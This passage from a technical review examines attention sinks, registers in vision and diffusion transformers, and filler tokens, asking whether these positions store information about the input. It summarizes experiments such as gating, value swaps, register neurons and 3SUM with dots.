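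Their example is a small model with two attention layers. It reads a row of numbers with a separator somewhere among them and must output the average of the numbers after the separator. Each vector has just two coordinates, one for the number and one for the tag. For the input 5, 7, separator, 2, 6, the correct answer is 4. If the separator starts with a tag of −100, the values are approximately:

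| | 5 | 7 | separator | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **Tag before the first layer** | −1 | −1 | −100 | −1 | −1 |
| **Tag after the first layer** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

In the first layer, the 2 and the 6 attend almost entirely to the separator. The value matrix reverses the sign of the separator's tag, so each receives +100. The separator also attends to itself, which cancels its tag. The causal mask prevents the 5 and the 7 from attending to the separator. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to every token with a large tag, which gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

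The separator is essential here, but it stores nothing about the numbers, because its vector is the same for every input. It supplies a shared signal, and the useful information is which positions receive that signal. If the separator summarized the numbers before it, its vector would change with them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with certain weights can use this mechanism to solve tasks like averaging as the separator's tag becomes infinitely large. They describe this as a proof that such tasks require the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't rule out other solutions.

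There is also some evidence of tags in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. In one head in layer 3, later tokens attended to two different sinks. A plot of the main directions of variation in the head's output showed the tokens grouped by which sink they attended to, and similar groups appeared in the residual stream in layer 17. Tags would produce these groups, but tokens that attend to the same sink may also be close together in the text and have similar content. A better test would be to remove the tag direction and check whether later layers behave differently.

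Their own intervention was much broader, removing half the model's weights with each of three compression methods. Two of the methods destroyed some sinks, while the third, OATS, preserved them. All three compressed versions scored similarly on MMLU when the prompt had no solved examples. The OATS version began to outscore the other two as the researchers added up to five examples. They argue that the sinks help the model keep the examples apart. But the methods change weights throughout the model, so the OATS version may have scored higher because it preserved other abilities better. Two of the three researchers had designed OATS.

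The abstract of the later version, *Attention Sinks*, states more cautiously that the mechanism can solve the toy problem and emerges in training on it. It also reports that probes can recover meaningful information from tags, such as whether a statement is true. That would be more than a constant label, and might mean that a sink at a full stop contains a summary. However, the strength of a tag also depends on how much attention each position gives the sink. If that attention varies with whether the statement is true, a probe could detect the variation even if the sink's own vector never changes. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

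*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects hallucinations, plausible but false statements that a model generates, using only the amounts of attention that sinks receive. These amounts evidently carry information about the generated text, but they don't show what the sinks contain. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, which fits poorly with the idea that attending to a sink is a pure no-op. Attention to a long value vector adds something substantial to the attention layer's output, although it could add the same thing every time.

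Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, propose that sinks share another function, which is to provide a stable coordinate system for comparing other vectors. A reference point is most useful if it stays the same from text to text, so this theory doesn't require a sink to store content either.

### Models trained without sinks

Another way to find out what sinks do is to give a model a different way of doing it. One option is to add a learned number to the denominator of the softmax:

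$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the usual attention score and $b$ is a number the head learns. The weights no longer have to sum to one. If there are ten tokens, each with a score of −3, and $b$ is 0, the tokens together receive 33% of the attention, while ordinary softmax would give them 100%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a learned term of this kind.

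Gu and colleagues added an extra key with a zero value vector, which works in almost the same way. It replaced the first token as a sink without making predictions worse. Neither device can hold any information about the text, so this is some of the best evidence that ordinary first-token sinks don't need to store any.

Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged but multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number that can be close to zero if the head has nothing useful to add. Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed that this reduces both sinks and massive activations. Sun and colleagues tested several versions by training Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens. They calculated the sink ratio using the method of Gu and colleagues. Lower perplexity is better.

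| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Separate gate for each output channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Separate gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads at a position | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate for each channel, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Gate that depends only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
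| Extra normalization after each attention or MLP block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sinks nearly disappear when a gate depends on the current vector and controls heads or channels separately, but many remain when the gate doesn't depend on context. Sun and colleagues conclude that an ordinary sink is a learned substitute for a gate.

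A gate can scale down a head's output, but it can't supply missing information about the text. If the model's predictions depended heavily on content stored only at sinks, we would expect a gate to be a poor replacement. The gated model's good perplexity is therefore some evidence against that dependence, but it doesn't prove that the sinks in an ordinary model are empty, because a model trained with gates can learn to store content elsewhere. Perplexity is also an average, so it could stay good even if the model did worse on tasks that need a particular fact from earlier in the text.

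The last two rows show that sinks and massive activations can occur separately. Extra normalization removed most of the massive activations but left nearly all the sinks. The argument that massive values make all sinks look alike is weaker for such a model. The first token still can't store anything about later text, but a sink at a full stop might be able to hold more information.

Training only on later predictions reduced sinks but made massive activations ten times larger. Sun and colleagues think that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can ignore distant words by putting its spare attention on the first token. Barbero and colleagues' theory of over-mixing seems to predict instead that longer texts increase the need for sinks. Barbero and colleagues' models trained on texts of up to 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while Sun and colleagues found a sink ratio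 of 42% with a maximum of 256 tokens. The models and measurements differ too much to settle the disagreement, but neither explanation requires sinks to store content.

### Sinks that move in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with heavily masked or noisy text and revise all of it over many steps. They have no causal mask, so even the first position can attend to the whole text and could store a summary of it.

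*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention-weighted average position of the sinks at every step of generation in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two autoregressive models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. This position barely moved in the autoregressive models. In the diffusion models, its variance was orders of magnitude larger, and the sinks tended to drift from earlier to later positions.

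This contrast is partly due to how the models work. An ordinary model never recalculates the vectors at earlier positions, so a sink there can easily remain one, whereas a diffusion model recalculates every position at each step. The movement shows that a diffusion model doesn't need one permanent location for its sink, but the vector at the sink could either stay similar from step to step or contain different content each time.

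Myrzakhan and colleagues cite a study of diffusion language models by Rulli and colleagues (2025), in which hiding the strongest sinks during generation caused only minor drops in performance. In ordinary language models, removing sinks can cause severe damage. If the result holds widely, diffusion models don't depend much on whatever their strongest sinks contain. But because these models attend in both directions, they may have copies of the same information elsewhere, or other positions may take over as sinks.

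The pruning experiments of Myrzakhan and colleagues are weaker evidence. Their method reduces the influence of sinks on which weights are removed, but the pruned model can still attend to sinks. With half of LLaDA's weights removed, this adjustment raised average accuracy over eight tests from 52.70% to 53.18% with one pruning method, and from 52.34% to 52.36% with another. Sinks may be a poor guide to which weights matter, but gains this small are almost no evidence about what sinks store.

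### A full stop that is also a sink

A full stop in an ordinary language model is the hardest case because it may be a sink and, unlike the first token, it could also store a summary of the sentence before it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that Llama-2-7B has massive activations at the start token and at the first full stop or newline. Larger models in the same family differ, and the 13-billion-parameter version has massive activations only at the start token. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, Wong and colleagues show a sink at the 11th token of a prompt, whose key and value vectors are much shorter than those of ordinary tokens.

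The later sinks, at full stops and newlines, are unlikely to store a detailed summary of the preceding text if Sun and colleagues are right about how they form. In the early layers, these tokens have unusually large normalized vectors, and at their positions many heads attend mainly to the token itself, whatever text came before. The full stop therefore takes in almost as little from other tokens as the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its vector moves towards the direction that triggers massive activations, and an MLP amplifies it.

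In Llama-2-7B, this amplification happens in the second of 32 layers, so the full stop has had few layers in which to collect information. Afterwards, its normalized vector is nearly constant, so its queries should be too. That would make it hard for attention heads at that position to select different information in different texts.

Some information about the text must still reach the full stop eventually, because the model predicts the next word from that position. In the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B, an MLP cancels the massive activations. Any content in the other coordinates then returns to its normal scale, and the last attention layer can collect more. This could help the model predict the next word without giving later positions a summary, since they could read that content only in the last layer.

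In other models, a position has more layers in which to build a summary before it becomes a sink. In Qwen3-8B, massive activations appear in the seventh of 36 layers. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in a DeepSeek model have ordinary key and value vectors until layer 22. Such a position could collect and pass on information in the early layers and then act as a sink in the later ones, so whether it stores information would depend on the layer. Wong and colleagues did not test this, and they leave open how these sinks affect the model's output.

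The best evidence that delimiters store summaries may come from full stops that aren't strong sinks. Marks and Tegmark patched information about truth at a full stop in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, where massive activations occur only at the start. Their prompt also contained two complete examples before the statement, so its full stop was not the first delimiter. Tigges and colleagues found that average vectors could not fully replace those at the commas in film reviews, so the commas held content specific to each review, whether or not any were sinks.

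Researchers can separate a token's role as an attention sink from its role in storing information by replacing its value vectors, first with those from another prompt and then with an average. For example, one prompt might begin "The soup was awful." and another "The soup was lovely." Both then ask whether the writer enjoyed the meal. While the model processes the first prompt, researchers replace the value vectors at its full stop with those from the second and check whether the answer changes to "yes". They then repeat the run with value vectors averaged over many prompts. Finally, they prevent later positions from attending to the full stop.

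| What the full stop provides | Values from the other prompt | Average values | No attention to the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a constant signal | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | General performance may fall |
| Only a summary | Answer moves towards "yes" | Model is less sure of "no" | Model is less sure of "no" |
| Both | Answer moves towards "yes" | Model is less sure of "no", but otherwise works normally | Model is less sure of "no", and general performance may fall |

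Replacing only the values while freezing the attention weights keeps the sink's share of attention unchanged. In models with rotary encoding, it also avoids mixing up positions, because the rotation affects keys and queries but not values. The average used as the replacement should come only from full stops that are sinks at the same layers, because an average that includes ordinary full stops might not behave like either kind.

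If the answer doesn't change, the full stop may still hold a summary, because later positions can also read "awful" directly. Researchers can check this by replacing the values at the words of the sentence and leaving the full stop alone. If the model still leans towards "no", the full stop holds some of the original judgement. Repeating the swap one layer at a time would show whether a position stores a summary before it becomes a sink. Brauer and colleagues used a similar swap at filler tokens, where the input text gives even less reason to expect stored content.

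## Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any position can draw on the whole image, unlike the start token of a language model. Many turn a few uninformative positions into attention sinks, and a probe on one of these positions can often identify what the image shows. A register is a position that holds information about the whole input instead of its own token or patch. Some models develop registers during training, and designers can also add them.

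A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and treats each patch as a token. It converts the patch's pixels into a vector and adds information about the patch's position in the image. Most of these models also have an extra token, [CLS], that doesn't correspond to any patch. Its final vector represents the whole image and is useful for classification. The final vectors of the patches are useful for tasks that need local detail, such as outlining objects.

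### High-norm patches

In many vision transformers, maps of the [CLS] token's attention have bright spots in empty background, such as sky. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to patches whose final vectors are about ten times as long as those of other patches. They found such patches in DINOv2 (trained on images alone), OpenCLIP (trained on images with captions) and DeiT-III (trained on labelled images), but not in the older model DINO.

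In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches have a norm below 100, while 2.37% have a norm above 150, the threshold Darcet and colleagues chose. These high-norm patches separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40 and appear only after about a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest have them, but OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have them even in the smaller "base" size.

High-norm patches look very similar to their four neighbors, so the model can discard what they show without losing much. Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to test whether it does. One probe identified a patch's exact position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% of the time for high-norm patches. Another probe, which reconstructed the patch's pixels, made larger errors on high-norm patches, although plain background should be easy to reconstruct. They seem to have used the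 same probes for both kinds of patch, so the unusual length of the high-norm vectors, rather than missing information, may explain some of the difference.

They then trained classifiers to recognize what an image shows from the vector of a single patch, chosen at random from either the ordinary or the high-norm patches. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent on eight of their 14 datasets.

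| Dataset | [CLS] | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 99.4 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Aircraft models | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Car models | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| Bird species | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Pet breeds | 96.9 | 47.8 | 94.1 |
| Textures | 85.2 | 63.1 | 84.9 |

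High-norm patches did better than ordinary ones on all 14 datasets. Most of the gaps are very large, but the ImageNet gap is only about three points. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and use them to "store, process and retrieve global information". The probes support the claim about storage, since the information can be decoded from these patches, but they don't show that the model retrieves it.

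### Adding registers during training

If a model overwrites patches because it needs space for intermediate results, adding spare positions should prevent the overwriting. Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens, called registers, to the input. Their starting vectors are learned and are the same for every image. The model processes registers like any other token and discards them at the end, so no training objective directly specifies what they should store.

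The idea came from work on language. In *Memory Transformer* (2020), Burtsev and colleagues added memory tokens to the input, which, according to Darcet and colleagues, improved machine translation. The new finding in 2023 was evidence that vision models were already doing something similar without added tokens.

DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III no longer had high-norm patches when trained with registers. The table compares each model trained without and with registers. Higher values are better, except for depth error.

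| | DeiT-III | with registers | OpenCLIP | with registers | DINOv2 | with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| Labelling each region of an image (ADE20k) | 38.9 | 39.1 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Error in estimating depth (NYUd) | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.702 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.366 |
| Finding objects without labels (VOC 2007) | 11.7 | 27.1 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

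Many of these differences are so small that they could be chance variation between training runs. The exception is finding objects without labels, where DINOv2 gained 20 points and DeiT-III gained 15. LOST, the method used for this task, compares patch vectors with each other, so a few extreme vectors can badly distort its results. OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers. For that model, Darcet and colleagues compared value vectors, which contained hardly any trace of the high-norm patches even without registers.

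One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but Darcet and colleagues used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. A probe on a high-norm patch identified aircraft models 73.3% of the time in DINOv2 without registers, and a probe on the register did so 71.1% of the time in a version with one register. Scores for [CLS] and for ordinary patches hardly changed, so the register seems to have taken over the role of the high-norm patches and little else.

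### Register neurons

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found how high-norm patches form. In the base version of OpenCLIP, these patches first appear after the MLP in layer 6, and the [CLS] token starts attending to them immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP are consistently very active at the high-norm patch. In the large version of DINOv2, the same thing happens at layer 17, with fewer than 25 neurons.

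To find these register neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues averaged each early-layer neuron's activation at high-norm patches across many images and kept the most active neurons (ten in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2). To try to move the high-norm patches, they copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became high-norm and drew attention from [CLS], while the original high-norm patches became ordinary. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even with activations as high as those of the register neurons.

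Which neurons are active therefore matters, not just how active they are. Register neurons write with large weights to a few particular coordinates, much like the super neurons that Li and colleagues found behind the first-token sink in Llama-2.

This gave Jiang and colleagues a way to add a register without any training. They appended a token of zeros to the input and moved the activity of the register neurons there. The token absorbed the long vectors, and the spots in the attention maps disappeared. For the large DINOv2, the results were close to those of a version trained with registers:

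| | Original | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Labelling each region (ADE20k) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Error in estimating depth | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Finding objects (VOC 2007) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

A classifier that used only the test-time register's vector scored 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as one that used a high-norm patch, compared with 73.3% for one that used a patch from the center of the image. The register is an added token that starts out empty, so the information must have reached it through attention.

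Jiang and colleagues also provided causal evidence that high-norm patches lose their local content. Writing the name of another object on a photograph can make the CLIP model misclassify it, and these attacks worked 50.5% of the time. When the researchers moved the high-norm vectors onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing in the image (7.6%). This result doesn't depend on a probe, so it avoids the doubts about how probes handle long vectors.

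### How widely the findings apply

Darcet and colleagues ran most of their analysis on a single model, the giant version of DINOv2. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and extended it to other models, including Swin and PVT, two families that progressively merge patches into larger ones.

| Original finding | Holds in | Does not clearly hold in |
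|---|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm patches | giant DINOv2 | large DINOv2 |
| High-norm patches need a large model | DINOv2 | DeiT-III, OpenCLIP, PVT and Swin |
| They form where neighboring patches look alike | giant DINOv2, DeiT-III, OpenCLIP | Swin (weak effect), PVT |
| They lose the detail of their own pixels | giant DINOv2, DeiT-III, OpenCLIP, PVT | Swin |
| They classify the image better than ordinary patches | giant DINOv2, DeiT-III, OpenCLIP, Swin (slightly) | PVT |
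| Registers remove the spots without lowering accuracy | DINOv2 | not tested in the others |

On ImageNet, high-norm patches in the giant DINOv2 scored 68.3% and the other patches scored 50.0%, a much larger gap than the original three points. High-norm patches also led by about ten points in the base OpenCLIP and the medium DeiT-III. In PVT they scored lower than the other patches, with 63.5% against 69.3%.

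Some of the disagreements are smaller than they look. Darcet and colleagues had already reported high-norm patches in smaller versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so the dependence on model size was a finding only about DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues found high-norm patches in the large DINOv2, but noted that the largest norms shrink in the last layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the output of that layer, so they may have missed patches that had unusually high norms one layer earlier.

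The results on position are less consistent. In the base OpenCLIP, probes predicted the positions of high-norm patches correctly slightly more often than those of ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), though their average error was larger for high-norm patches. In PVT, the probe predicted the position of high-norm patches correctly every time. It is quite possible that these patches always formed in the same place, which would make the prediction trivial. Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the top 2% of patches by norm as high-norm, and PVT's final grid has only 49 positions, so each image has about one such patch.

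Adding the registers to a classifier's usual inputs, the [CLS] vector and the average of the patches, raised accuracy from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large DINOv2 and lowered it slightly in the two smaller versions. [CLS] seems to already contain any information the registers hold about an image's class.

### Image-specific content or a constant vector

Researchers also disagree about a more basic question, whether the high-norm patches in the giant DINOv2 hold information about the image. In *SINDER* (2024), Wang and colleagues argued that these patches have nearly the same vector in every image, pointing in a direction they could predict from the model's weights. If so, a classifier should not be able to identify what the image shows from one of these vectors, but Darcet and colleagues' classifiers could.

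Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They found that the register with the longest vector in the giant DINOv2 has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few enormous coordinates dominate this measure, so a high value doesn't show that the register is constant. For example, if two images give a register the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.9998, although the second coordinate separates the images perfectly.

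Layer normalization changes these raw vectors before attention uses them. It rescales each vector, which leaves the angle between the two unchanged, but it also multiplies every coordinate by its own learned weight, which can change the angle. If the learned weight is 0.01 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, the vectors become proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0. Lappe and Giese found that normalization does shrink the register's largest coordinates before attention. The matrices that produce keys and values can also ignore those coordinates.

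This shows that a register can carry image-specific information despite its nearly constant direction. To see whether the model uses that information, Lappe and Giese restricted the last attention layer so that [CLS] could attend only to patches or only to registers. They then checked whether the output still ranked the same images as similar. In the small and base models, patches alone gave an almost perfect match. In the giant model, the match was poor with patches alone and better with registers alone.

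If every register contributed the same vector to every image, the output from registers alone would vary only with the amount of attention each register receives, and could hardly be used to tell images apart. The result is therefore good evidence that the giant model's [CLS] token gets image-specific content from registers. It also means that a clean attention map can be misleading, because the patches that [CLS] attends to may have little influence on this model's output. In one example, the contribution from the patches was almost unrelated to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

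Evidence from OpenCLIP suggests the opposite. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons of the base model to zero, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Accuracy returned to 71.3% when they gave every attention head one extra key and value, averaged over the test-time registers of 1,000 images. The model needed these extra vectors to attend to, but they could be the same for every image. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had found something similar for massive activations in language models.

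Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested this more directly by swapping a sink's value vector for the one from another image. They first divided the sinks in pretrained vision transformers into no-ops, which have very short value vectors, and sinks that have value vectors of normal length and add nearly the same update to every position that attends to them, which they call broadcasting. They then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the patches' final vectors.

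| Change | Sinks with short values | Broadcasting sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | little effect | large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value | little effect | much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Use the sink value from another image | little effect | much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | large effect | large effect |

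Broadcasting sinks therefore contribute something, but in the heads tested their contribution was mostly the same for every image. Registers don't change these findings much. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, the registers took over most of the attention that had gone to other sinks. Both kinds of sink reappeared among the registers, and most had short value vectors.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fesser and colleagues measured the effect on patches, while Lappe and Giese measured the effect on [CLS]. The same register could give patches a constant update and [CLS] a summary of the image. The model in which a constant worked for classification was also small, and in the small DINOv2 models [CLS] mostly reads from patches. So image-specific content in registers may matter mainly in very large models and mainly to [CLS]. A good test would be to swap the registers'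 value vectors between images in the last layer of the giant DINOv2 and check whether the [CLS] output follows the donor image.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, argue instead that registers hold concepts and high-norm patches hold texture. They decomposed the tokens' vectors into features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a vector from a few active features. Removing the five most active features from the registers reduced the similarity of the model's output to the original by 48%, compared with 0.3% for high-norm patches.

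The comparison has two serious problems. It used the small DINOv2, which has no true high-norm patches, so the top 2.37% by norm were probably ordinary patches. And removing the five least active features from the registers did almost as much damage (47%). The choice of features evidently made little difference, and the damage may have come just from replacing the registers with the autoencoder's imperfect copies. Varma and colleagues interpret the similar figures as a sign that registers stabilize the model instead of storing particular concepts.

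### Registers in image generators

A long vector and useful content can occur at different positions. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, studied models that generate images by gradually removing noise. These models have no high-norm patches, probably because the training objective covers every patch, so each patch has to keep its local content. When the researchers added registers, some developed very long vectors, even though there were no high-norm patches to replace.

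They then trained a separate classifier on each register to identify the image's class. Classifiers trained on the registers with the longest vectors were correct only about 2% of the time, while some trained on registers with shorter vectors reached about 90%. The registers that acted as attention sinks were therefore largely different from those that stored information about the image. In the giant DINOv2, the high-norm patches seem to serve both functions, perhaps because a model without added registers has few positions that it can safely overwrite.

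Registers also improved the generated images. After 200 passes through the training data, the base model's FID, an error score that compares generated images with real ones, was 5.30 with registers and 7.39 without them. The benefit was smaller or absent in models that work on compressed versions of images, and one type did worse with registers.

Image generators can also use existing tokens in this way. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in some text-to-image models, the main attention sinks are the fixed formatting tokens around the user's prompt, which also help convey the prompt's meaning.

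### Adding registers to a trained model

A spare token added to a model trained without registers doesn't automatically become one. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes adding one learned register to the image generator FLUX.1 while keeping the original weights fixed. The position that had most often been the strongest attention sink was still the strongest 12.4% of the time, down from 13.0%. Scores for following the prompt rose slightly.

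*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot controller, reports a similar result after adding eight registers to an existing model's image encoder and continuing to train the whole model. Early in that training, the high-norm patches were unchanged and the registers had barely moved from their starting values.

Register neurons probably explain this. In a trained model, these neurons already respond to plain patches, so an extra token changes nothing until they respond to it instead. Jiang and colleagues caused this shift by editing the neurons' activity directly. A model trained with registers from the start can learn to activate the neurons on the registers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes two methods that need less training. One adds registers to a trained vision model without retraining it in full, and the other trains only a single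 sink token.

### Registers in language models

In a language model, what an added token can store depends on its position, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A register at the start of a text therefore cannot gather information from the text that follows, at any layer. In a vision model, a register can attend to every patch from the first layer onwards, and high-norm patches typically form only around the middle of the network, after many layers in which they can gather information.

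Such a token can still be useful as a sink. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, dedicated sink tokens in language models concentrate attention that would otherwise be spread over several tokens and make very long texts easier to process. The survey also describes a learned prefix meant to help a hardware-design language model keep the structure of a specification. In both cases, the added tokens supply something constant, like the zero-value key that Gu and colleagues tested.

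Memory tokens worked in translation because the encoder usually has no causal mask, so they can attend to the whole source sentence, just as registers in a vision model can attend to the whole image. In a model with a causal mask, an added token can hold information about a text only if it comes after that text, as filler tokens do when placed between a question and its answer.

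## Filler tokens in theory and in models trained to use them

Filler tokens, such as dots between a question and its answer, have no content of their own. Pause tokens are a learned version of them. Researchers insert pause tokens during training and inference, and ignore the model's predictions until the last pause token.

Filler dots add width to a model's computation but not depth. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, adds depth because the model feeds each written step back in at the first layer. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Think before you speak* that *M* written tokens in a model with *L* layers allow about *M* × *L* operations in sequence. In a model with 24 layers, ten written tokens would therefore allow about 240 sequential operations, while ten dots would leave the number at 24.

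Extra tokens add serial steps in recurrent networks, unlike in transformers, because a recurrent network carries its state from each token to the next. In *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) tested extra tokens in a small recurrent network. Some sentences became easier to predict, but average performance was unchanged on one dataset and slightly worse on three.

### An early null result

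In 2023, the evidence suggested that language models got no benefit from filler. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps because of its content or only because the extra tokens allow more computation. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant, and replaced its reasoning with "..." tokens. For each question, the number of these tokens ranged from zero to the length of the longest of 100 sampled chains of reasoning. Accuracy did not rise on any test and fell slightly on some, including TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such long rows of dots in training.

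Lanham and colleagues concluded that models do not use extra computation alone for helpful but unstated reasoning. However, most of their tests left little room for filler to improve accuracy. Even written reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 points on six of the tests, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. It raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but such problems often need steps that depend on each other, which filler can't supply. The model also had not been trained to use filler. Some later models benefit from filler without such training, but in 2023 it was unclear whether a transformer could use it at all.

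### A small 3SUM problem

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a model can learn to use filler tokens for computation. They trained a small model on 3SUM, a problem that suits parallel computation. The model receives a list of numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10, meaning that their sum ends in 0.

Take the list 2, 7, 5, 1, 6. It has ten pairs, so suppose that ten dots follow the list and each one handles a pair. In the first layer, the dot for 2 and 7 attends to both numbers and stores the last digit of their sum, which is 9. In the second layer, it looks through the list for the number that would complete the sum, which is 1, and finds it. The other nine dots do the same for their own pairs at the same time:

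| Pair | Last digit of sum | Number needed | Found elsewhere in the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| 2, 5 | 7 | 3 | no |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 7 | yes |
| 2, 6 | 8 | 2 | no, the only 2 is already in the pair |
| 7, 5 | 2 | 8 | no |
| 7, 1 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| 7, 6 | 3 | 7 | no, the only 7 is already in the pair |
| 5, 1 | 6 | 4 | no |
| 5, 6 | 1 | 9 | no |
| 1, 6 | 7 | 3 | no |

In the third layer, the answer position attends to the ten dots and outputs "True" if any of them has a match. Three dots do, because 2, 7 and 1 form three different pairs.

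This method takes three layers however long the list is, because no pair depends on the result of another. Only the number of dots grows, from ten for five numbers to 66 for twelve. Without the dots, the model has to do the same work at the positions of the numbers and the answer. The causal mask makes this harder, since the position of the 7 can attend only to the 2 and itself.

### Results with and without dots

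Pfau and colleagues used a harder version, in which each item is a group of digits and three items must add up to zero in every digit. They trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter Llama model from scratch on ten million examples. With six items of three digits each, the model could learn the task with or without filler. With 12 items, it was correct 100% of the time with filler and 66% without, which they describe as near random. The models without filler trained on the data for five times as long.

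For lists of eight items, filler helped only when each item had at least six digits. Pfau and colleagues therefore doubt that adding ordinary whole numbers would be complex enough for filler to help a large model.

Their second task encodes the numbers and reveals the code only in the last token of the question. The model has to count the pairs that add up to zero. It can't decode the numbers as it reads them, because the causal mask prevents earlier positions from using the last token. The filler consisted of the coded numbers repeated with dots between them. The best of five models scored 93.6% with filler, 78.7% with no intermediate tokens and 95.1% with written reasoning.

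The 3SUM comparison does not isolate the effect of the dots, because half of the training examples for the filler models contained written reasoning instead of dots, while the models without filler saw only questions and answers. The written reasoning might have helped even without dots. On the second task, however, Pfau and colleagues trained a model without filler on a mixture that included written reasoning, and it did worse than one trained only on questions and answers.

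### What the filler positions contain

Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots held useful information in a model trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots. They froze everything before the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That roughly fits the method of adding up pairs, since 14 items form 91 pairs and there were about two dots for each pair.

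A retrained layer might solve part of the problem itself, so they ran a control on an easier version that a model could solve without filler. On that version, the layer reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots. The layer therefore doesn't need many dots just to function, and the steady rise in accuracy with more dots on the harder version suggests that the dots held information about the particular list.

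This is mainly evidence that the information can be decoded, because the layer that reads it was retrained. The original model's high accuracy with filler suggests that it uses the information too. But the experiment doesn't show what each dot stores. To test for the method in the table, researchers could replace the vector at one dot with the vector from a list in which that pair has a match, and check whether the answer changes to "True".

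### Learning to use the dots

The models learned to use filler only when their training data also included the right kind of written reasoning. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler alone, with 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as without filler.

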